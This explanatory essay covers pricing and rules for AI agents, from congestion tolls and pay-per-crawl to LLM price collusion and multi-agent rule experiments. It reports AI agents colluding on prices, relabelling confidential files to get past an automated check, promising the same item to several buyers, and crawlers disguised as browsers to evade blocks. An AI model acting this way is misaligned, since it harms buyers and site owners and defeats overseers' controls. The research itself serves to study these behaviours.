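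On roads that are close to jamming, a small reduction in traffic can raise speeds a lot. Morning speeds rose by 51% in the Holland Tunnel, where traffic had been moving at 10.8 miles per hour, but by only 7% on the Manhattan Bridge, where it had already been moving at 23. This sensitivity may also help explain London's experience, since a small loss of road space can undo a large gain in speed.

Air quality is a weaker argument for the toll. The MTA's anniversary announcement cites a Cornell study that found a 22% fall in fine particles in the zone, but the MTA's own evaluation found no significant change, and Cook and colleagues found little effect.

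In February 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that he was terminating the agreement that allowed the programme. A court blocked the termination in May 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, and tolling never stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) reports that the federal government appealed in June, arguing that an agency can reconsider its own approvals. The appeal was still pending on November 30, according to *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026).

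By then the MTA's lawyers had a new argument, because on November 18 the Federal Highway Administration had offered other cities $100 million in grants that could pay for congestion pricing (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

### Who pays and who gains

Opponents of the toll expected it to push traffic into poorer areas such as the Bronx. The early evidence was mixed, and Cook and colleagues first found that speeds on Bronx roads had fallen by 2.5%. Their later slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, use data up to June 2025 and show speeds rising there too. The MTA counted 7.4% less traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, compared areas on either side of the zone's boundary and also found little sign of displaced traffic. But Cook and colleagues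 cite a study of Milan in which traffic grew on roads that bypassed the centre.

The people who pay the toll have mostly been worse off so far, as in the example of the 3,200 drivers. According to estimates in the slides, the 274,000 daily car trips into the zone cost an average of $7.90 each and save less than three minutes. If an hour is worth $40, these drivers lose a net $1.7 million a day. Drivers on another 27.3 million daily trips outside the zone pay nothing and save time worth $3.6 million. That averages about 12 seconds per trip, which few drivers would notice, and it is debatable whether saving 300 people 12 seconds each is worth as much as saving one person an hour. These figures exclude the value of what the toll revenue buys.

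Trips into the zone sped up by similar amounts for people from rich and poor neighbourhoods, but the $9 toll is a larger share of a small income. Low-income drivers can get half off after their first ten trips in a month, so someone who drives in 20 times would pay $135 instead of $180. The larger benefit for poorer residents is probably better public transport, though it will take years to build and does little for someone whose job requires a car.

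The charge also varies by type of vehicle. A taxi passenger pays 75 cents a trip and an Uber or Lyft passenger $1.50. The MTA says the fees each vehicle collects in a day add up to about the daily toll for one car. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) object that private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone, so a scheme that falls mainly on their drivers is unfair and relatively ineffective. By Pigou's formula they are right, because a taxi delays the cars behind it as much as a private car does.

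### Tracing drivers who do not pay

To charge a toll, the city has to know who drove in, but nobody has to decide who caused the jam. Cameras and electronic tags identify each vehicle, and the MTA mails a bill to owners without a tag. Running the system cost $105 million in the first ten months, or about 18% of the revenue.

Some drivers avoid the toll by using "ghost plates", which are fake, altered or covered, and others ignore the bill. Unpaid bills across the MTA's tolls, including its bridges and tunnels, rose from $147 million in 2022 to nearly $350 million, according to Streetsblog NYC's *MTA Demands Albany Deal With Toll Evasion Already* (2026). New York's speed cameras can read temporary paper plates, but even a legible plate may be useless because other states do not share the owners' details, according to Streetsblog NYC's *DOT Re-Ups With Speed Camera Operator But Temp Tags Are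 Still Unticketable* (2026).

The police therefore still have to find drivers who evade the toll. The MTA reports 1,644 arrests in the campaign against ghost plates. Finding these drivers is much easier than working out who caused a traffic jam, because each evader owes a definite sum.

Other drivers avoid the toll lawfully. On weekdays, the only hour when more vehicles entered than before the toll was 4 to 5 a.m., just before the full rate begins. The toll is partly meant to encourage this shift, since the streets are emptier then. Geotab, which sells vehicle-tracking services, found that commercial fleet vehicles went from about 4.0 to 4.6 trips a day, which spread each day's toll over more trips.

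### Choosing a price or a limit

New York could instead have capped the number of cars, much as arXiv caps papers. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains how to choose between a price and a limit when the authorities do not know how much people would lose by cutting back. They can set a price without knowing how many uses will result, or set a limit without knowing what people will give up to meet it.

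Suppose a website expects the ideal load to be 100 requests a second. The hundredth request is worth 10 cents to its sender and does 10 cents of harm by slowing the site for others. Each further request is worth 0.1 cents less than the one before. The site can charge 10 cents per request or admit only 100 requests a second, and both give the same result if its estimate is right.

Now suppose every request turns out to be worth 4 cents more than the site expected. Agents send 140 requests under the charge but still send 100 under the limit. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the harm grows as requests increase.

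| | Each request does 0.025 cents more harm than the last | Each request does 0.4 cents more harm than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal number of requests | 132 | 108 |
| Loss with the charge (140 requests) | 4 cents a second | 256 cents a second |
| Loss with the limit (100 requests) | 64 cents a second | 16 cents a second |

If each additional request is worth b less than the one before and does d more harm, and the surprise is u, the charge is better than the limit by u²(b − d)/(2b²). The charge is therefore better when value falls faster than harm rises, and the limit is better when harm rises faster. Uncertainty about the harm does not affect the choice unless it is correlated with uncertainty about value.

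A service that crashes at its 101st request clearly needs a limit. The choice between a limit and a price is less clear for ordinary city traffic, because the harm rises gently on some roads and steeply on others. A price also determines who gets in, although those willing to pay the most may simply be the richest. A site can use both by charging at all times and refusing requests only when it is close to failing.

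### Charging AI crawlers for each page

Crawlers are programs that automatically fetch web pages to train AI models or answer users' questions. Their traffic can be expensive to serve. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive requests. People tend to read popular pages, which are stored on servers near them, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the central servers at greater cost.

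On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began a private test of "pay per crawl". A site's owner sets one price per request and decides whether each crawler enters free, pays or is blocked. When a crawler that must pay requests a page, it receives the price and the standard web code 402, "payment required". It can then repeat the request and agree to the price. Its first request can also include a maximum price, and if the site's price is no higher, the crawler gets the page at once. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

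The scheme needs a way to identify crawlers, as number plates identify cars. Crawlers that take part sign their requests with a cryptographic key, so nobody else can run up charges in their name.

There is little evidence that crawlers are paying. In August 2025, Cloudflare said that its network was sending more than a billion "payment required" responses a day, but that figure does not show how many crawlers paid. Large publishers such as News Corp had already negotiated licences directly with AI companies, so the scheme matters most to sites too small to do that. An AI company has little reason to pay a small site if another site offers the same facts for free.

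Pay per crawl also differs from a congestion toll in Pigou's sense, because the site sets the price to earn money, partly to replace the visitors it loses when an AI model answers their questions instead. The price could be far above the cost of serving the page, or below it when the site is overloaded. A single price for the whole site also doesn't vary with the popularity of the page or how busy the hour is. Still, charging money has an advantage over the computing puzzles once proposed for email, because the site receives the payment, whereas a puzzle only uses electricity.

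### How an agent's response may differ from a driver's

A toll changes traffic because the person who decides whether to drive usually also pays the toll. An AI agent, however, spends someone else's money. If its instructions are to finish the task at any cost, it may pay any price, and if it has no budget, it may skip a page that its user would have paid for. A user with a flat monthly subscription might never notice the charge, so the price would have to influence the company that runs the agent. That company could set spending limits or teach its models to weigh the price of a page against its value.

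Agents that do respond to prices could all send their requests at the same moment. New York's drivers shifted by minutes to avoid the full rate, but most people will not get up at 4 a.m. to save a few dollars. Agents can run at any hour, so if a website halved its price at 9 p.m., 10,000 waiting agents might all send a request in the first second. A site that can handle 100 requests a second would need 100 seconds to clear the backlog, and the discount would have caused the congestion it was supposed to prevent. Lowering the price gradually, as in Vickrey's model, would spread the requests out.

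Unlike a driver who pays a toll, an agent can also copy what it buys. Its operator can pay for a page once, store it and use it to answer a million questions. This reduces congestion because the site serves the page only once, but it is bad for a publisher that hoped to be paid for each reader.

The easiest way for a bot to avoid the charge may be to look like a person. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers this way. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, barred all crawlers from them, and then asked Perplexity's service about their contents. The service gave detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity used others that imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's and that an assistant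 fetching a page for a user is not a crawler.

The Ninth Circuit's later ruling on Amazon makes that second argument harder to dismiss for assistants that work inside a customer's browser. A site that cannot tell such an agent from its user must either let both in free or charge both. Charging both would make human readers pay for congestion they did not cause.

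## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

When sellers' pricing programs stop undercutting one another, buyers pay more. Sellers who agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which is illegal. But programs can reach similar prices without any agreement, communication or instruction to cooperate, and then it is unclear whom to punish and for what.

### How a program learns not to cut its price

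Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated programs that set prices for competing products over and over again. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later put language models in the same kind of market. Each unit costs a seller $1, and a seller that cuts its price attracts some of its rival's customers but not all of them. With two sellers, the demand formula gives these profits per period:

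| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| First charges $1.66, second charges $1.92 | $41.20 | $20.10 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because when both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing its own price for one period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. If both sellers charge $1.92, one that cuts to $1.66 gains about $7 in the first period. But if its rival responds and both end up at $1.47, each earns about $11 less per period than at $1.92, so a single period of retaliation loses the seller more than the cut gained.

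Calvano and colleagues' programs discovered this by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for each price it could charge after each recent combination of prices. After every period it revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next period).

Here a is the speed of learning and d is the weight given to the future. At first, the programs try many prices at random. A price cut raises the profit in the formula, but if the rival's prices tend to be low afterward, the estimate for the next period falls and the program comes to rate the cut as a bad choice. If the rival tends to match high prices, the estimates for high prices rise. After a cut, the trained programs lowered their prices for several periods and then gradually raised them again, although nobody had programmed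 them to retaliate.

High prices alone do not prove that programs have learned to retaliate. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. But two copies of UCB competing against each other stayed close to the highest price allowed. UCB favours prices that have paid well or that it has seldom tried, and it does not predict how a rival will react.

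There is also some evidence from real markets. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) reports that Assad and colleagues found algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations was associated with higher markups. But many economists doubted that Q-learning posed much of a threat in practice, because it needs long and expensive training and competitors can easily exploit it.

### Language models and a few words in a prompt

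Language models remove that obstacle because they can set prices without further training. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was a program.

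The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One told agents to explore many strategies but avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second version gave them no new information.

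Fish and colleagues then tested whether concern about a price war helped keep prices high. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

Agents mostly retaliated only mildly against lower prices. When one agent's price was $1 lower, the other's next price was on average about 10 cents lower with the first version of the instructions and 2 cents lower with the second. At those rates, the cut from $1.92 to $1.66 would still have been profitable. The agents may therefore have been avoiding a price war that would not have happened, though a large, sudden cut might have provoked a stronger response than these averages suggest.

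The main results are from a model that is now old, but Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour with GPT-5.2. Bichler and colleagues found that how a seller uses the model can matter as much as the wording. Agents that set a price every period after seeing the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller makes every sale. Other agents saw a summary of how their own prices had performed, then chose several prices and a probability for each, and did this every 25 periods. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

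When the researchers mixed different kinds of agents, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge a little less. The first occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. An investigator looking for identical prices would miss this pattern. Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's prompt and underlying model is not enough.

Coordination doesn't always hurt buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) describes programs that both set prices and bid for advertising. If enough customers find it hard to search for alternatives, the programs learn to keep their bids low, which reduces sellers' costs and can bring prices below the competitive level. A ban on all coordination between programs would also prevent these price reductions.

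### High prices without an offence

Causation is fairly simple with two sellers. If either charged $1.47, the high prices would probably not last, so each agent passes the but-for test, which none of the ten agents overloading a service could pass. The sellers' records would also show every price. But charging a high price is not normally an offence. Competition law mostly forbids agreements between competitors, and there may be no agreement here.

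Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would collude with other sellers and is assured that it would not. Several merchants could do this in good faith, and their agents could still keep prices high. Even an honest investigation would then find nobody who had intended the high prices.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, distinguishes four ways in which algorithms can be involved in collusion. According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), businesses can:

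- agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement;
- exchange confidential information through a shared algorithm or data service;
- use programs that react predictably, for instance by following a leader's price rises and punishing cuts;
- use advanced AI that learns to coordinate without anyone intending it.

Finding a culprit works well for the first two. In 2016, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Shared-service cases are less direct, but the service gives investigators one place to look. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords, settled a case by making commitments about its future conduct, according to the law firm Bristows. One such settlement can change the advice many landlords receive.

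Bristows also reports that the Danish competition authority issued a formal warning about an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. In one example, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average. If carpenters follow these suggestions, the average rises, even though each suggestion might seem harmless. Suppose five carpenters charge $40, $45, $50, $55 and $60 an hour. If the two below the $50 average raise their prices to $50, the average becomes $53, and three carpenters are now below it. If everyone keeps following the advice, all the prices approach $60.

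Competition law is much harder to apply to two agents that don't buy a shared service or exchange private data. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, targets pricing algorithms that competitors share. Its main prohibition covers using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, so it does not obviously apply to agents that settle on high prices independently.

Other rules make it harder to blame the software. Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement on October 30, 2026, and DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents,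 which act for individuals. For businesses, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* states that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible".

These rules determine who is responsible for an offence. They do not prohibit high prices, so a seller can accept full responsibility for its agent's prices without having broken any law.

One solution is to change what investigators have to prove. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes a test based on pricing data instead of evidence of communication. A seller passes if its prices would be competitive under some plausible combination of costs and demand, and otherwise fails, whatever it intended. This should protect many honest sellers, but it may also pass a seller whose high prices could be due to high costs.

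The CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy poor competition without establishing whether the businesses had any understanding with each other. Using this power is closer to changing the rules than to finding a culprit. It screens markets for signs of algorithmic collusion and offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels. The reward could lead someone to expose an agreement or a shared data service, but nobody can report collusion between agents if none of their operators knows about it.

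### Steering buyers to sellers that cut prices

A marketplace that can make undercutting more profitable doesn't need to prove collusion. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that show a seller to more buyers when the seller lowers its price.

Suppose a marketplace shows buyers only the cheaper of the two products in the earlier example, and alternates between them when the prices are equal. If both sellers charge $1.92, each earns about $27 per period on average. If one seller then cuts its price by one cent, it gets all the sales and earns about $53. Without this rule, the most profitable price cut would raise a seller's profit by only about 22%.

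However, the rule also makes a price war more damaging to sellers, because two sellers competing to be the only one displayed may end up earning almost nothing. Sellers that care enough about future profit may therefore still avoid cutting prices. They can also split the profits by taking turns at being the cheaper one.

In simulations with Q-learning programs, Johnson and colleagues found that large benefits might require rules that also consider past prices and treat sellers unequally. For example, a marketplace could keep favouring the seller that cut its price first until a rival beat that price by a clear margin. The others could not simply take the next turn, and retaliation would cost them more. Such rules disrupted the programs' sharing of the market and led to low prices. A marketplace needs little information about the sellers to use such rules. Johnson and colleagues also showed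 mathematically that the rules can help even when sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude.

These rules have drawbacks for innocent sellers and for buyers. An honest seller may get less exposure than a rival with the same price, and buyers see fewer products. In the theory behind the simpler rule, buyers gain if sellers compete and the marketplace hides no more than about two thirds of the products. But if sellers keep colluding despite the rule, buyers are worse off than without it.

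A marketplace can soften the rule to keep more products visible. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) describes a marketplace that hides any product priced above a ceiling. The ceiling is the lower of the two sellers' prices, but never less than about 1.31 or more than a fixed maximum. Two sellers that both charge 1.31 or less therefore both stay visible, so they have less reason to keep undercutting each other. In this version, the marketplace does not know the sellers' costs.

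These results come from models and simulations, mostly with learning algorithms simpler than language models. A capable agent might try to get around the rule by advertising a low price and adding a large delivery fee. The approach also requires a marketplace that controls what buyers see, so it would do little to lower prices at petrol stations or airlines that sell directly to customers.

### Published rules with automatic fines

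*Institutional AI* reports an experiment from January 2026 that combined rules for everyone with penalties for individual firms. The experiment was based on the market in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where two firms each decide how much of two products to make. The more they make of a product in total, the lower its price. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs are reversed.

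In that earlier study's market, competing firms would each make both products, charge about $63 and earn about $1,440 per round. If each firm instead made only the product it could make more cheaply, and just enough of it to maximise profit, the price would rise to $70 and each would earn $1,800. The study's language-model firms divided the market without communicating in all ten reported runs with these costs.

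The January experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of its six configurations paired two copies of one model, and the other three paired different models. The researchers ran each configuration 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first condition, the firms maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division.

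In the third, the researchers published rules with penalties and enforced them automatically. A program checked the firms' output for warning signs, such as each firm specialising in one product or both changing output in the same direction at once. A firm that triggered the rules first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Repeated violations could lead to a suspension, during which the firm produced nothing. Firms could reduce their penalties by returning to normal production. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status and how to recover.

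| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (level 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect, and the average collusion level rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Pairing different models also did little to reduce collusion. This conflicts with research by Keppo and colleagues, cited by the CMA, in which larger and more varied groups of agents were less likely to collude.

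Becker's condition helps explain why the fines worked. In the example above, dividing the market gains each firm about $356 a round, while the first fine would cost it $630. A firm that expects to be fined more than about 56% of the time would do better to compete. At the highest fine, a 20% chance would be enough. But deterrence was far from perfect, as the program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in all.

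This regime combines both responses. The rules applied to every firm and stated the penalties in advance, but the program still had to detect violations and penalise particular firms. It could do so without proving an agreement because the rules defined the forbidden pattern by its visible effects. It also had complete records and only two firms to monitor, neither of which could return under a new name after a suspension.

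The experiment's biggest weakness is that it measured collusion much as the enforcement program detected it, by how far firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was. The fines gave firms a reason to improve those figures whether or not buyers benefited. Total profit was about 16% lower than with no rule, which suggests a real change, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

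The rules might also penalise innocent firms. A firm that can make a product more cheaply will sell more of it, and an automatic detector can wrongly flag this as market division. The thresholds are set to limit false accusations, but this means they miss some early collusion. Capable agents could also learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

Firms under the enforced rules also received more information than firms under the written ban, including regular updates on their status, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of collecting the fines either. Announcing the penalties alone might have achieved part of the improvement.

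New competitors also could not enter the market in the experiment. If Keppo and colleagues are right that collusion is less likely when there are more agents, making it easier for new sellers to enter could reduce collusion without fines.

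## Experiments that change only the rules for groups of AI agents

Rules are hard to judge in the real world because other things change at the same time, as the roadworks did in London. In a simulation, researchers can keep the AI agents and their task the same and change only the rule. Several research teams did this in 2026. One rule they tested, a penalty on the whole group, has a much longer history in economics.

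### Penalising everyone when the group fails

Group penalties are meant for cases where those in charge can see a total but not who contributed what. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studied this problem in firms. Suppose four workers can each add $100 to their team's output through effort that costs them $40. If they split the output equally, a worker who makes the effort gets back only $25 of the $100, so nobody works. Now suppose an employer pays out the full $400 if the team produces it, and nothing if the team produces less. Each worker then earns $100 for $40 of effort and would lose the $100 by slacking off, so the employer doesn't need to find out who slacked.

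This works only if the employer keeps the $300 that the team produces when one worker slacks off. If the workers shared it, each would get $75, so the slacker would end up with more than the $60 they would have from working.

In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a similar charge for pollution. Suppose ten farms drain into a lake, each tonne of fertiliser that reaches it does $10 of damage, and an inspector can measure only the total in the lake. Every farm pays $10 for each tonne the total is above a target and receives $10 for each tonne it is below. A farm that keeps one tonne out of the lake is $10 better off, just as if it paid a tax on its own runoff.

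One objection to both schemes is that they punish the innocent. If one farm releases five tonnes too many, all ten pay $50, including farms that did everything they could, and the inspector collects $500 for $50 of damage. Supporters can reply that if everyone responds to the charge, the total stays near the target and nobody pays much. But heavy rain could wash more fertiliser into the lake whatever the farmers do. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmström's group penalty does not generally produce the right effort when team members dislike risk.

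Another weakness is that a team can get stuck with nobody working. A worker who expects a colleague to slack off has no reason to work, because working would cost them $40 and earn them nothing.

### Who bears the loss after a failure

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested a group penalty against four alternatives. In each game, three agents running on the same model hold a total of 12 units of resources, often divided unequally. They are told to survive and become the richest, and they have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a shared threshold. If they are still short at the end, the game eliminates every remaining agent. Elimination represents consequences such as shutting an agent down or slowing it.

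The rules differ only in whom the game eliminates after an earlier round falls short: nobody, a random agent, an agent chosen by vote, the poorest agent or the richest agent. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 thresholds and ran 33,924 games on seven models. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random agent | Chosen by vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
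|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing the rule shifted average losses by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Six of the seven models lost least under the rule that imposed no penalty until the end of the game, which is in effect a group penalty. The other four rules end with the same group penalty but also remove one agent after an early failure, which increased losses for these six models. This is partly because an eliminated agent takes its remaining resources with it, making the threshold harder to reach.

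Unlike the other models' agents, Gemini 3 Pro's agents often contributed too little under the group penalty alone when the threshold was mid-range, much like the team in which nobody works.

Eliminating the poorest agent whenever a round failed gave the others a reason to let one fail. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must contribute 10 in total. The two richer agents could reach this threshold by themselves, but if nobody contributes in the first round, they lose only the poorest agent and keep their own resources for longer. Depending on the model, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games under this rule.

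Chen then tested how much the results depended on telling agents who would bear the loss. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the instructions named the poorest as the target. When Chen deleted that sentence without changing the game's mechanics, the rate fell to 22%, and average contributions rose from 29% to 129% of the threshold.

Chen concludes that naming the target causes the behaviour, since the payoffs were identical. But agents that had not read who would bear the loss also did not know that they were safe from it. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the word "poorest" from an ordinary response to knowing that someone else will bear the loss.

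Secrecy helped much less in three-round games, where the figure fell only from 87% to 65%. Agents worked out the rule by watching whom it eliminated. When the hidden target was the richest agent, secrecy raised losses by 29 percentage points, probably because that agent no longer knew it needed to contribute.

### Copying a rule from one platform to another

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most harmful for Claude Haiku 4.5. A platform that copied this rule because it had worked elsewhere could make things much worse if its agents ran on a different model. Chen therefore recommends approving a rule only for a particular setting and set of models, and testing it again when either changes.

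That is feasible for a company that runs all the agents. The company behind an open marketplace may not know which models visiting agents use, and the agents' operators can switch models overnight. Chen's games also never mixed models, so they provide no evidence about how a mixed population would respond.

Findings about which rules to avoid may transfer to other platforms more easily than findings about which rules to adopt. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 combinations for any of the seven models, so operators of another platform would have good reason to avoid a similar rule even without running their own test.

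### Written rules and automatic checks

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first results of POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. In the main experiment, an agent has a confidential file and must find a specialist to work on it. Using a specialist at another organisation earns 10 points, but the file may go there only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive content. Asking for approval first reduces the reward to 9. Using a specialist inside the organisation earns between 2 and 10 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Four models played each version under six sets of rules, with 384 episodes for each set.

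| Rule | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule, plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Automatic check of the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Automatic check of the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

The weaker check failed because agents could change the information it relied on. In some episodes, an ordinary step such as relabelling the file made it appear safe to send, although the original restriction still applied. All 22 violations happened this way, and DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them. No agent had been told to look for a loophole.

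The better-informed check blocked forbidden attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these the agent then completed the task properly. Under the detailed written rule, agents made no forbidden attempts in 384 episodes, but that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. An organisation that handled 10,000 such files a day could still have up to about 100 violations daily, so it would be wise to use a check as well.

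The experiment does not show that written rules are better than checks, because the detailed rule gave agents more information. It stated that relabelling leaves the restriction in place, while agents facing the weaker check learned only that it examined the current label.

In the *Institutional AI* pricing experiment, by contrast, a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect. One possible reason is that sending a file is a single act that an agent can recognise before doing it, while dividing a market takes two firms and many rounds. A firm may also specialise in its cheaper product without regarding this as collusion.

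Agents in POLIS also lost less by obeying. Asking for approval used up one point out of ten, whereas competing would have reduced each firm's profit by about a fifth. The detailed POLIS rule also specified what agents should do instead, and a shorter version with less guidance was much less effective. But the two experiments used different models, so none of these explanations is certain.

Publishing a limit can also lead agents to request more than they need. In another POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, with a cap of 30 each. When agents needed less than 30, 2 of 512 requests were for exactly 30 if the cap was hidden, compared with 23 if it was visible. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero.

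### Mediators, contracts and complaints

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules across four social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. The researchers told agents built on six models to maximise their own points, and scored the results from 0 (nobody cooperated) to 1 (everyone did).

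Without any added rule, the average score was 0.07. It rose to 0.59 when agents played the same partner repeatedly, 0.70 when they could let a mediator choose for them, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that moved points between players. With reputation, the score was only 0.32 when agents saw a new partner's past behaviour, and 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Reputation is the closest of these rules to culprit-finding, and agents used it badly. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

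In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tried similar rules in a simulated market. Each of 18 agents made one of three goods, needed the other two, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added as many as 16 programs that always cheated.

| Rule | Honest agents' average total gain |
|---|---|
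| Mediator that completes trades for both sides | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 1,352 |
| Automatic monitoring, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| No added rule | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

When both sides handed a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat, so nobody had to identify cheats. The two rules that made agents pay to pursue a culprit did worst. Ng and Shen say that agents left the cost of punishment to others, and that fees and possible fines discouraged complaints. That would explain why these rules didn't help, but not why they did much worse than having no rule. The groups under these rules were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived, so the procedures probably used up resources or discouraged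 honest trade.

The researchers ran each rule only once. When they replaced the simple cheats with AI attackers, the strongest attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13%, but the most basic attack increased them by 14%. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance. The mediator's 29% lead over the market with no added rule is more convincing than the small advantages of monitoring and cutting ties.

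Contracts were the best rule in CoopEval, but in this market they were no better than having no rule. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without the rule. A platform that copied contracts from CoopEval would still have to decide how agents agree on them, and that decision could determine whether the rule helped.

### Cheating in a second-hand market

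Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did the reverse experiment in *BazaarBench*, changing the agents' instructions but not the market's rules. They ran three simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 days. They then did 45 runs that each continued one of these markets for a week, with 20 of the agents running on one of five models.

The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. Agents running on each of the five models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in all. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised this to 107, although the new instructions didn't tell agents to break any rule. The market did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Doing so could prevent many of these double promises without anyone having to identify the sellers responsible.

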